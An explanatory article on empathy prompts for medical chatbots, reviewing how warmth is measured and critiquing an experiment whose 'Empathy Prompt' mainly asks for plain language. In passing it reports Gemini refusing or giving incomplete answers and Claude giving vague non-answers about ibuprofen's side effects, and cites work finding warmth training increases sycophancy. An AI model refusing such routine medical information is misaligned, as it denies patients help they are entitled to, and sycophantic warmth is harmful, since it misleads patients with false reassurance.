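# Empathy prompts for medical chatbots: how they change the emotional tone of answers, and why the effect depends on the model

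## What is an empathy prompt, and why give one to a medical chatbot?

An empathy prompt is an instruction that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation to make the answers warmer or more supportive. It can be a single sentence, such as "Acknowledge how the patient may be feeling, then answer in a kind and supportive tone." Developers of patient-facing chatbots like empathy prompts because anyone can write one in a minute, without access to the model's internals.

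Many people already use chatbots for health questions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, and a quarter use one to work out what is causing their symptoms (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). The health policy organisation KFF (2026) put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, compared with 230 million in January 2026 (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

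### How the instruction reaches the model

An empathy prompt is one kind of system prompt, or one line in a longer one. The system prompt is the operator's text about how the model should behave, and the patient usually does not see it. When a patient types a question, the operator's software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question, in that order, into one long text with special markers between the parts. The large language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the system prompt. At the next question, the software typically sends the whole text again with the new lines added, so the empathy prompt affects the tenth answer as well as the first.

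The model draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *s*, *h*, *q*; *θ*), where *s* is the system prompt, *h* the conversation so far, *q* the question, and *θ* the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. An empathy prompt changes *s* but not *θ*. Fine-tuning changes *θ*. A developer trains a finished model further on, for example, several thousand warm answers, and it then tends to write warmly without being instructed to. This requires data, computing power and some form of access to the parameters. A prompt needs none of these, and the operator can quickly delete it. But its effect depends on *θ*, which somebody else set, so two models can respond quite differently to the same prompt.

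As an example of a successful change of tone, suppose a patient writes that they started amoxicillin yesterday and now have loose stools, and asks whether to stop taking it. A plain answer might be: "Loose stools are a common side effect of amoxicillin and usually stop after the course ends. Continue the course as prescribed and drink plenty of fluids. Contact a doctor if the stools contain blood or if severe diarrhoea lasts more than four days."

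A warm answer might read: "I'm sorry you're feeling unwell, and it's sensible to ask before stopping. Loose stools are a common side effect of amoxicillin and usually stop after the course ends, so please keep taking it as prescribed and drink plenty of fluids. If you see blood in your stools, or severe diarrhoea lasts more than four days, please contact a doctor, and don't worry about wasting anyone's time."

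Both answers have the same medical content: one fact about the drug, two pieces of advice, and two warning signs. The warm version is nearly 50% longer. Adding "this is nothing to worry about" to it would have introduced a medical claim that the plain answer does not make. How often models add such claims when an operator asks them for warmth is disputed.

### Clinical empathy and empathic wording

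The usual definition of clinical empathy is the ability to understand a patient's emotions (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*). In practice it also involves acting on that understanding, which takes more than kind wording. A doctor who notices that a patient with a headache fears a brain tumour, because a parent died of one, will examine the patient and explain things with that fear in mind. The Consultation and Relational Empathy measure (CARE), a validated ten-item questionnaire, reflects this wider meaning. It covers listening, understanding and shared decision-making (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*).

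Empathic wording, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" or "it makes sense that you're worried", doesn't always accompany an understanding of the patient. A brusque surgeon may understand a patient very well and rearrange a whole treatment plan around their fears without expressing any sympathy. A chatbot can open every answer with sympathy but never ask a question that would reveal what the patient is afraid of. An empathy prompt most directly affects the wording. It might also lead a model to ask more and assume less, but a single reply to a single typed question leaves little room for that.

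*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinical ideal as calibrated emotional engagement, which medicine calls "detached concern". The doctor responds to the patient's feelings but keeps enough distance to think clearly and say unwelcome things. If that is the ideal, an answer can be too warm, and offering condolences in reply to a routine question about cholesterol would be a small failure of empathy.

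### Why developers want warmth

The main reason to give a medical chatbot an empathy prompt comes from evidence about human care. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathic care improves patients' quality of life and satisfaction and reduces pain and psychological distress. Developers hope that some of these benefits carry over to software. Barone and colleagues argue that when communication fails to meet patients' emotional or other needs, patients can become confused and anxious and lose trust in the people treating them.

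When and why people consult chatbots about health strengthens the case for an empathy prompt. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on the ChatGPT conversations of an opt-in US panel, health's share of all conversations peaks at about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few of those people have a doctor to call.

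Clinics have a more practical motive, because an AI draft that is already polite saves clinicians from having to add the politeness themselves. Electronic messages from patients have multiplied since 2020, and Richter and colleagues describe clinicians under time pressure replying late or tersely. Barone and colleagues cite a figure of more than 150,000 clinicians at over 150 institutions who already use AI to help with patient messages.

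None of this shows that warm text from a chatbot has the same effect on patients as a warm doctor. Howcroft and colleagues call the effect on patients' outcomes uncertain.

### How chatbots came to look more empathetic than doctors

Much of the interest in the subject goes back to *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023). They took 195 random questions that physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a fresh session of the chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three members of a team of five licensed health professionals compared each unlabeled pair of answers.

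The raters preferred the chatbot's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The average score on the five-point empathy scale was 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the physicians.

Two cases help show what the raters were responding to. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT began by saying it was sorry to hear about the accident and went on for three paragraphs. The raters gave ChatGPT's answer 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33. Another person had run head first into a metal bar. The raters scored the physician's bare list of danger signs higher for quality than ChatGPT's answer, 4.67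 to 4.33, but all three still preferred ChatGPT's answer.

Length is the obvious confounder, because the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%, so length probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. They also note that the five raters were coauthors, that nobody had validated the scales, and that nobody checked accuracy separately. (Barone and colleagues mistakenly report the result as a preference among Reddit users; no patient or forum member rated the replies.) The comparison may also have set a low bar for bedside manner, because the physicians were unpaid volunteers writing to strangers.

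*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also found the chatbot's answers more empathic. The paper also coded the wording of the answers. The chatbot's had more validation, more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to follow up, and they were less directive and seemed less hurried. These are all features of text that a developer can ask for in a prompt.

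By late 2024 there were enough such comparisons to pool. Howcroft and colleagues found 15, of which 13 showed a statistically significant advantage for at least one chatbot. The other two were both in dermatology. They could combine the numbers from a slightly different set of 13 studies, all of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings, was 0.87 in the chatbot's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. Howcroft and colleagues translate this as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that the chatbot's answer in a pair will seem more empathic than the other.

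Results varied widely between studies, from −0.99 for dermatology questions to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints. The heterogeneity statistic *I*² was 97%, which means that chance explains almost none of this variation. The pooled difference was 1.03 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5. The interval for GPT-3.5 included zero, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Both models are now several generations old.

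In their newer review, Richter and colleagues got a similar figure, 1.02, but pooled only four studies. They found no randomised trials, whereas Howcroft and colleagues had counted one, of a hospital reception chatbot that worked under human supervision.

More studies of the same design would not fix the main problems with this evidence. In every comparison that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, observers rated written text, so clinicians got no credit for tone of voice, nods or pauses. None of the raters was the person who had asked the question. Six studies took questions or replies from public forums, and in only two did clinicians answer their own patients with access to the records. Fourteen of the 15 studies used custom measures of empathy, most often a single question. Blinding may also be less effective than it appears. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about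 medicines, three evaluators each read 70 chatbot answers and recognised 69, 70 and 70 of them as AI-written.

These studies support a narrow claim, that chatbots' written answers usually seem kinder to onlookers than those of busy clinicians. None of them told the chatbot to be empathetic, so they measured the models' default warmth and can't show the effect of an empathy prompt. The one model built specifically for medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2, used less empathic language overall than the dermatologists it was compared with, and the researchers who tested it attributed this partly to the lack of such an instruction. That explanation is plausible, but testing it requires running the same model on the same questions with and without the prompt.

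### What an alignment mechanism would have to do

Barone and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind. They conclude that their "Empathy Prompt", the label for one condition in the experiment, acts as a "controllable alignment mechanism". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to behave as the people responsible for it intend. An alignment mechanism is anything those people can use to do this, such as a training method, a filter on the output or a sentence in a system prompt.

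The word "controllable" promises quite a lot. A dial on a ventilator is controllable because a nurse knows what a quarter turn will do. For an empathy prompt to deserve the same description, it should pass four tests:

1. It moves the model's behaviour in the intended direction. Answers that were cold become warmer, and answers that were already warm do not become cold or gushing.
2. It does so by a predictable amount, so that an operator can say in advance roughly how much warmer the answers will be.
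3. It has no harmful side effects, such as wrong facts, false reassurance or missing warnings.
4. It still works when the model changes, because the operator's supplier will replace the model, perhaps several times a year, while the prompt stays where it is.

A short instruction can do well on the first of these and still disappoint on the rest, as an example unrelated to warmth shows. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) gave 11 models patients' descriptions of symptoms and checked whether each reply recommended the right next step: ask for more information, manage at home, see a doctor, or get urgent care. They then repeated the test with a minimal instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Scores ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 out of 100 without the instruction and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it. Ten of the 11 models improved, but an operator using the eleventh would have gained nothing.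 And when the right step was to ask the patient for more information, only 33.5% of the replies written under the instruction did so, and many recommended care too early.

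## How is the emotional tone of an answer measured?

To test whether an empathy prompt makes answers warmer, Barone and colleagues measured warmth mainly with two classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. Other researchers have coded sentences by hand, asked people for ratings, or had a language model rate the answers. The choice of method matters a lot because two of these methods can give opposite results for the same answers.

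### Sentiment and emotion classifiers

A sentiment classifier labels the emotional tone of a text. The one Barone and colleagues used labels a whole answer as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. Developers usually train such classifiers on labeled reviews, social media posts and similar texts.

Sentiment is a poor measure of warmth. A warm condolence letter is full of sad words, and an impersonal form letter can bring good news about a tax refund. Each answer also gets only one label, so a kind opening line may not change the label if three paragraphs about side effects follow.

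The emotion classifier is finer-grained, returning a probability for each of 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral"). The labels come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by human readers. Barone and colleagues counted the most probable label for each answer and took "caring" as the main sign of a supportive tone. Counting only the top label makes the results sensitive to small changes in wording. If one such change moves "caring" from 0.39 to 0.41 and "approval" from 0.41 to 0.39, the answer is counted as "caring" instead of "approval", the same shift that a complete rewrite could produce.

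Reddit comments are also mostly short reactions to other people, unlike reference text about disease. Some of the test questions came from MedQuAD, a collection of questions and answers from official US health websites. "Approval" was the dominant emotion in 78.4% of the official answers, although a paragraph on the symptoms of kidney disease, for example, expresses no approval. The label probably just marks confident factual statements, so a fall in "approval" doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot has become more critical.

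Barone and colleagues use Cramér's *V* to compare how two systems' answers are spread over the sentiment classes. *V* is 0 when both systems have the same share of answers in every class and 1 when they have no class in common. On MedQuAD, it was 0.08 between Med-PaLM 2 and the official answers, and 0.45 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the official answers. For two systems, *V* = √(*χ*²/*n*), where *n* is the total number of answers and *χ*² measures how far the counts are from what equal shares would give. A large *V* shows that two systems differ, but not which is warmer. *V* also ignores the order of the classes, so a move from very negative to negative counts as much as a move from very negative to very positive.

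### Illness words and tone

The most serious problem with general-purpose sentiment tools is that they score illness words as negative. Words like "pain" and "failure" usually come from an unhappy writer in a product review, but in a medical answer they often just name the topic.

Suppose a patient asks about the outlook for pancreatic cancer that has spread to the liver. A plain answer might be: "Pancreatic cancer that has spread to the liver is incurable. Chemotherapy can slow the disease and reduce the pain." A warmer one might be: "I'm so sorry you're facing this. Pancreatic cancer that has spread to the liver is incurable, but chemotherapy can slow the disease and reduce the pain, and your team will support you all the way through."

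A simple word-list score for each answer is the number of positive words divided by the total number of positive and negative words. The plain answer has four negative words ("cancer", "incurable", "disease", "pain") and no positive ones, so it scores 0. The warm answer adds one positive word, "support", and a fifth negative word, "sorry", so it scores 1/6, or 0.17. A brusque reply to a different patient scores 0.67: "It's only eczema, so it's harmless. Use a good moisturiser, and read the leaflet next time." It has two positive words ("harmless" and "good") and one negative word ("eczema").

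Sentiment tools often misread ordinary medical words. Weissman, Ungar and colleagues (2019), in *Construct validity of six sentiment analysis methods*, ran six general-purpose tools on 793,725 notes about intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The word one tool's dictionary matched most often was "pain", which counted as negative and appeared 658,808 times. The next was "patient", which counted as positive. *Evaluating the Applicability of Existing Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis Techniques*, a study of feedback to trainee doctors, attributes the positive score for "patient" to the adjective, as in "a patient teacher". "Right" also counted as positive, even in "only moving right arm", and "bs", staff shorthand for breath sounds or bowel sounds, counted as negative, presumably because the dictionary's makers meant the swear word.

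The six tools also disagreed with one another. The median share of positive sentiment in a day's notes was 0.71 with one tool and 0.09 with another. The second was the only neural network among the six, so the problem isn't confined to word lists. But with four of the tools, patients were less likely to die on days when their notes scored as more positive, even after Weissman and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness. The scores therefore contained real information, but about how sick the patient was. Weissman and colleagues distinguish the sentiment of a term like "cardiac arrest" from the clinician's own attitude, as when a note calls someone "unpleasant and uncooperative", and a measure of bedside manner needs to capture that attitude.

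Later comparisons with human readers are not much more encouraging. *Using natural language processing to explore differences in healthcare professionals' language* compared VADER, a popular word-list tool, with a clinical psychologist who rated about 100 clinical documents without seeing its output. The two ratings matched for 61% of the documents. Most of the mismatches were between neutral and an adjacent category, and most of these involved texts by neurologists.

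Sentiment tools built from medical text agree better with clinicians than general-purpose tools do. According to *From Sentiment to Signal*, a review of work in critical care, their scores correlate with clinicians' labels at 0.62 to 0.84, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for general-purpose tools. This improvement probably doesn't help with empathy prompts, because the sentiment in a clinical note largely reflects the patient's condition. *Sentiment analysis of medical record notes for lung cancer patients* describes a general dictionary that researchers recalibrated on 3.5 million notes and then checked against patients' treatments and platelet counts. A tool that tracks platelet counts well could still fail to distinguish a kind answer from a curt one.

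People can apparently judge tone separately from topic when asked. In *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes* (Morsy, Peters and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 165 hospital notes from the patient's point of view and labeled each one twice, once for the emotional effect of the language alone and once with the medical facts included. They agreed with each other about as well on the language alone (Cohen's kappa 0.71) as with the facts included (0.76). Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

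Software did badly at the same job. Morsy and colleagues measured each tool's match with the annotators by F1, where 1 is a perfect match, and the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.37. A clinical word list scored lowest. With the facts included, the annotators called 60% of their sample neutral, whereas VADER called only 1% of the full set of 16,447 notes neutral. The test used hospital notes, not chatbot answers. Its language models were also small, so a current large model might do considerably better.

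Barone and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers are general-purpose and may miss nuances of medical language, and they report no check of the labels against human readers. Their own data give reason to doubt the labels. The sentiment classifier labeled 37% of the official MedQuAD answers very negative, although these are calm reference texts. It labeled 82% of Claude's plain answers very negative, partly because it scores hedged language as negative. Patients ranked the two sources in the opposite order, rating Claude's answers 3.1 out of 5 for emotional tone and the official ones 2.3.

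Asking a model the same questions with and without an empathy prompt keeps the topic constant, which removes part of the problem. But an answer can still lose illness words without becoming kinder. Replacing "most patients die within a year" with "this can be a serious condition" will probably improve the sentiment score, even though it tells the patient less.

### Coding sentences by hand

Human coders can classify an answer sentence by sentence, using a codebook of definitions and examples, and report how many sentences fall under each code. The coding is slow, but readers can inspect the codebook and dispute its definitions. A sentence's topic can still affect how its tone is coded. The codebook that Burns and colleagues (2026) used in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* lists "COVID-19 can be lethal" as an example of fear, though a doctor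 could say it calmly. Agreement between their two coders, measured by kappa, was 0.64 to 0.81 when they worked alone and 0.81 to 0.86 after two rounds of joint review.

A narrower measure counts only supportive statements. EPITOME, a scheme from online mental health support, has three codes: emotional reactions (expressing warmth or concern), interpretations (showing understanding of the person's feelings or experiences) and explorations (asking about them). It measures what an empathy prompt is meant to change much more directly than sentiment does, because "I'm sorry you're facing this" raises the answer's score even when the next sentence is about cancer.

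Counting supportive statements doesn't show whether they were appropriate. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, trained two lay annotators to judge this from patients' questions alone. Under their scheme, a question calls for sympathy if the person asking is in distress, but not if it is routine or purely factual. On 1,296 questions, the annotators' kappa was 0.52 for whether an emotional reaction was appropriate and 0.40 for interpretation. This agreement is only moderate, even after three rounds of training, so careful readers would often dispute a study's assumption that more supportive statements are better. GPT-4o agreed more closely with the annotators, at 0.61 and 0.66, but those figures cover only questions on which the two annotators had already agreed, which were presumably easier.

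### Ratings by people and by language models

Researchers check all other measures against human ratings, since warmth depends on how readers take a text. The rater reads a question and an answer and gives a score, usually from 1 to 5. The scores depend heavily on the item's wording. The patients in the study by Barone and colleagues rated their agreement with the statement "The tone felt supportive and reassuring", which combines two separate qualities. An answer that tells someone to go to the emergency department now may be supportive but should not be too reassuring.

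Human ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores an answer, given the question and scoring instructions. A judge can consider context that a word list misses, but its scores depend heavily on the instructions. When Morsy and colleagues prompted a small DeepSeek model for the general sentiment of their notes, it classified 99% of them as neutral. When they asked instead how a patient would feel on reading the same notes, it classified 46% as neutral and 43% as positive.

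EMRank, a family of metrics from Luo, Warren and colleagues (2024) in *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions*, compares two replies instead of scoring them. A LLaMA model reads a patient's message, a physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply, then picks the more empathetic reply. Luo and colleagues tried this with zero, one and three worked examples in the instructions, and also took a majority vote across the three methods. They used 491 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They had told ChatGPT to reply with empathy, and its replies were chosen in 79% to 92% of the comparisons, depending on the method.

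Three patients who had had the same operation judged 70 of the pairs, and by majority vote they chose ChatGPT's reply in 73%. EMRank also favoured ChatGPT overall, but it matched the patients' choices poorly on individual pairs. The reported correlations for the versions with examples were mostly around 0.2, which is weak evidence for Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the metrics reliably indicate empathy. Even for the same replies, ChatGPT's share with one worked example ranged from 72% to 90%, depending on which example they used.

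Disagreement among the human raters may partly explain the poor match between the metrics and their verdicts. The three patients agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict (kappa = −0.15), so no metric could closely match all three.

### Testing the evaluators against people

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of automatic evaluators in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used everyday questions about topics such as stress, grief and money, and factual questions with a known answer. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic answer and a colder one with similar content and length, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral answer. People rated answers one at a time for empathy, from 1 to 5, and each answer received three to five ratings. Shi and colleagues counted the answer with the higher median rating in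 a pair as the more empathetic one, then checked how often each evaluator picked it.

SocioT Warmth, a score from earlier research, calculates warmth from the word probabilities of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It agreed with the human ordering in 31% of cases. GPT-4o agreed in 78% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%. Shi and colleagues also trained evaluators of their own on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings, including one that sorts answers into five levels. The averages hide a very large difference between the two kinds of pair:

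| Evaluator | Empathetic vs colder answer of similar length | Empathetic vs short neutral answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 99% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Five-level classifier from Shi and colleagues | 61% | 91% | 76% |

When the answers were of similar length, none of these evaluators did much better than chance. GPT-4o scored 50% on the everyday questions, which are closer to a worried patient's message than maths problems are. The near-perfect scores come entirely from pairs in which the empathetic answer was also longer.

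The similar-length pairs were hard to judge. In one, a user has packed all the kitchen utensils before a move and has no fork for a takeaway. The empathetic answer calls this frustrating and tells the user not to be too hard on themselves. The "non-empathetic" answer begins "These things happen to everyone", which many readers would find kind enough. Shi and colleagues had toned down stock apologies and reassurance so that an evaluator couldn't succeed by spotting them. An empathy prompt may well produce those stock phrases, which would make the difference easier to detect than in these pairs.

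### Relative and absolute judgments

Shi and colleagues found that people gave the same text very different scores but tended to agree on which of two answers to a question was more empathetic. This pattern follows from a simple model in which rater *j*'s score for answer *i* is *r*ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢ is the answer's warmth, *b*ⱼ is the rater's leniency and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. When the same person scores two answers, leniency cancels out of the difference, leaving *w*₁ − *w*₂ plus noise. For example, a harsh rater may give 2 and 3 where a generous one gives 4 and 5, but both put the answers in the same order.

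Differences in raters' generosity cancel out only if the same person scores both answers. Shi and colleagues prevented direct comparison by never showing a participant two answers to the same question. Their human orderings therefore compare scores from different groups, and with three to five ratings per answer, one group may have been more generous. This could explain some of the near-chance agreement on pairs of similar length. The three prostate cancer patients showed that people can disagree even when they compare answers directly. People probably agree when one answer is clearly warmer, but not when both are decent.

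### The effect of length

An answer's length can raise or lower its score. SocioT Warmth gave the reply "OK." a score of 0.153, but gave only 0.091 to a caring reply that offered sympathy and a willingness to listen. This bias towards short texts probably explains why it agreed with people in only 12% of the comparisons with short neutral answers, far worse than guessing. LLM judges may instead favour longer answers. Shi and colleagues suggest that wordiness, fluency and politeness can easily sway a judge when two answers differ little in empathy. Their test can't show how much of the 99% and 100% was due to warmth rather than length.

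Answer length also affects hand coding. A raw count of supportive sentences favours longer answers, which have room for more of them. Dividing by the total number of sentences favours shorter answers, because one "I'm sorry to hear that" makes up 20% of a five-sentence reply but 5% of a twenty-sentence one.

Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting the length of answers in advance. Luo and colleagues told ChatGPT to stay within 100 words, and its replies averaged 104 words against the physicians' 78, a much smaller gap than in the Reddit comparison by Ayers and colleagues. But a limit also changes the answers being tested. A chatbot may seem kind partly because it explains things at length, and a model that has to fit sympathy into 100 words may leave out a warning to make room.

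## What did the main experiment compare, and did its prompt ask for empathy?

Barone and colleagues had language models answer the same medical questions under two instructions, a "Base Prompt" and an "Empathy Prompt". They compared the results with each other and with answers from doctors and health institutions. In the "Empathy Prompt", which they give in an appendix, they tell the model to write in plain language but don't mention empathy, feelings or kindness. If the answers came out warmer, that may be because they were less formal.

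### The questions

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019) built MedQuAD, the institutional source, by crawling websites of the US National Institutes of Health, as described in *A question-entailment approach to question answering*. They wrote rules for each site that turned section titles into questions, so the questions did not come from patients. A section called "Symptoms" on a page about gout would become something like "What are the symptoms of gout?", with the section's text as the answer. Barone and colleagues label these texts "Physician Answer", but they are reference material for the general public, not replies to particular people. According to a dataset description on the AlphaNeural website, the public version lacks 31,034 answers, including those on drugs and supplements, because of copyright. The remaining answers are probably mostly about diseases, so they will contain many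 illness words, which could affect the scores of a sentiment classifier that reacts to such words.

iCliniqQAs, the conversational source, consists of questions that patients typed on a consultation website and the replies that doctors wrote to them. These patients describe their own symptoms and often their worries, and the doctors answer them directly.

Barone and colleagues used only about 50 questions from each collection. For MedQuAD, they grouped the material by readability and picked questions from across the groups. For iCliniqQAs, they took ten questions from each level of medical severity. Neither sample matches a clinic's inbox. In the iCliniqQAs sample, for example, the gravest cases are as common as the most trivial ones. Balancing one sample by readability and the other by severity could also account for some of the differences between the datasets.

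With 50 questions, each answer counts for two percentage points, and a share of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. Comparing two answers to the same question is more precise, because the question's difficulty affects both, but small differences in the percentages still mean very little.

### The models

The experiment used five models: Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral; Google's Med-PaLM 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; OpenAI's GPT-5; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It's not entirely clear which version of Med-PaLM was used. The study calls the model open-source, which Med-PaLM 2 is not, and cites a 2022 paper that describes Med-PaLM 2's predecessor.

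Gemini often refused to answer or gave incomplete answers, so Barone and colleagues used it only to reword doctors' answers. The comparison between the "Base Prompt" and the "Empathy Prompt" therefore covers four models on two datasets, or eight pairs of conditions.

The main experiment used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The software picks token *i* with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the model's score for that token and *T* is the temperature. A token that is twice as likely as another at *T* = 1 becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely at *T* = 0.1. The model will then give nearly the same answer each time, so chance explains little of the difference between two prompts. But many chatbots run at a higher temperature, and their patients would see more variation than this experiment could detect.

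### What the prompts contain

The "Base Prompt" tells the model to act as a helpful, respectful and accurate doctor. It also tells the model to answer from "the provided context", use a formal, scientific tone and the third person, and write continuous prose without bullet points.

The "Empathy Prompt" tells the model to act as a medical professional and "reformulate answers using simple and accessible language" without losing scientific accuracy. It asks for short sentences, common words and a natural flow, with no dense jargon or lists. Its last line asks the model to optimise readability, for example by lowering the Flesch-Kincaid and Fog scores, the two readability measures that Barone and colleagues later used.

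In a third condition, rephrasing, the model had to reword the doctor's answer for a non-expert without changing the meaning or adding information. The prompt tells the model to keep a "professional, supportive tone". It is the only one of the three prompts that asks for anything like warmth, even though another has "empathy" in its name.

The printed templates for the other two prompts have a slot only for the question, although the "Base Prompt" mentions context and the "Empathy Prompt" mentions answers to reformulate. This may have affected some models' answers a lot. When Barone and colleagues asked about the side effects of ibuprofen under the "Base Prompt", Claude replied that reactions vary, that some people notice "discomfort or sensitivity", and that a healthcare provider could help. Gemini declined to answer. The other three models listed ordinary side effects such as nausea and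 dizziness.

Barone and colleagues attribute the evasive answers to safety guardrails and a lack of clinical context. But the side effects of ibuprofen are on the leaflet in every box, and a model can list them without knowing anything about the patient. An instruction to use context that isn't there seems to explain Claude's vagueness at least as well. If so, switching Claude to the "Empathy Prompt" both made the language plainer and removed an instruction that Claude could not carry out.

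### Two descriptions of the same prompt

In the main text, Barone and colleagues describe the condition as "empathy-enhanced" and as a request for emotional awareness. In the appendix, they call the same prompt "clarity-focused" and say that it works "without stylistic emotional bias". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the prompt's printed wording fits only the appendix's.

Their hypothesis about the prompt has the same problem. They predicted that the prompt would mainly change the emotional style of the answers and that readability would improve indirectly, "rather than [through] explicit textual optimization". But the prompt tells the model to optimise readability and names the scores, so an improvement in those scores can't be evidence of an indirect effect.

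The appendix may not show exactly what Barone and colleagues ran. Its templates use the chat format of Meta's Llama 2, which isn't the native format of GPT-5 or Claude, so the text they sent to those models probably differed at least in its markers. The code may also have added the missing context, or an earlier draft of the prompt may have included a line about emotions. Their code and data are public, and the exact wording there matters more than any description of it. If the prompt they ran did ask for emotional awareness, much of the following argument would no longer apply. But they give the wording in the appendix, and it's reasonable to trust it.

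### Formal language as a confounder

As printed in the paper, the experiment compares formal language with plain language. It has no condition in which a model writes its own answer after being asked for empathy, so it can't show how such a request affects the answer.

It also has no neutral starting point. Barone and colleagues call the base answers "zero-shot" and "non-prompt-engineered", as if these were what the models write by default. In fact they had told the models to be formal and scientific. If *W* is the average warmth of the answers under a given prompt, the difference they measured has two parts:

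*W*(plain) − *W*(formal) = [*W*(plain) − *W*(default)] + [*W*(default) − *W*(formal)]

The first bracket is the warmth an operator would gain by adding the "Empathy Prompt" to an ordinary chatbot, and the second is the warmth the formal prompt removed. Suppose readers would rate a model's answers 3.5 out of 5 for warmth by default, 2.5 with the formal prompt and 3.5 with the "Empathy Prompt". The experiment would show a gain of one point, but an operator who added the "Empathy Prompt" would gain nothing over the default.

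The formal prompt is likely to reduce warmth. The third person alone rules out most kind remarks, since "I'm sorry you're in pain" uses both "I" and "you". A model that follows the rule has to write "patients with persistent pain should consult a physician", while one answering in plain language might write "if the pain doesn't go away, see your doctor". Neither sentence expresses sympathy, but the plain one seems friendlier because it addresses the reader.

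An emotion classifier might well react the same way. *GoEmotions* (2020), the source of the labels, defines "caring" as displaying kindness and concern for others, and "approval" as having or expressing a favourable opinion. When people show concern in Reddit comments, they sound much more like someone giving direct advice to "you" than someone making an impersonal statement about patients. A shift from "approval" to "caring" could therefore come from pronouns and everyday words, without any added sympathy.

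GPT-5's answers to the patients' own questions count against this explanation, because "caring" was already the top label for 92% of them under the formal prompt. Formal instructions evidently don't suppress this label everywhere. GPT-5 may not have followed the third-person rule when answering worried patients, or the classifier's label may depend on the patient's topic as much as on the wording. Formality more plausibly explains the changes on MedQuAD, where the questions contain no emotion.

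Four prompts would separate the effect of asking for empathy from the effect of plain language: a formal prompt and a plain one, each with and without a sentence asking for empathy. The effect of the sentence would be the average difference it makes to the two prompts, and the effect of plain language would be the average difference between the plain and formal versions. Barone and colleagues tested only the two prompts without the sentence. Running the other two on 50 questions would have cost very little.

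The name "Empathy Prompt" has some justification, because plain language can be a form of empathy, as when a doctor realises that a frightened patient hasn't understood and starts again without the jargon. Patients also rated the prompt's answers as more supportive than the base answers in all eight comparisons, so the difference isn't just an artefact of the classifiers. But an operator who wants this result would do better to copy the instructions about short sentences and common words than to write "be empathetic", because the results from Barone and colleagues don't predict what that wording would do.

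### An instruction that does ask for warmth

For comparison, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) mostly covers fine-tuning, but it also tests a system prompt asking for warmth on three models that had not been retrained. The full prompt is in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The prompt tells the model to write as if it were the user's "closest and most supportive friend", express empathy specific to the user's situation, acknowledge and validate feelings, offer reassurance, and give gentle comfort along with difficult information.

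| | "Base Prompt" | "Empathy Prompt" | Rephrasing prompt | Warmth prompt of Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Formal, scientific, third person | Simple words, short sentences | Clear language, short sentences | Informal, with contractions and "we" |
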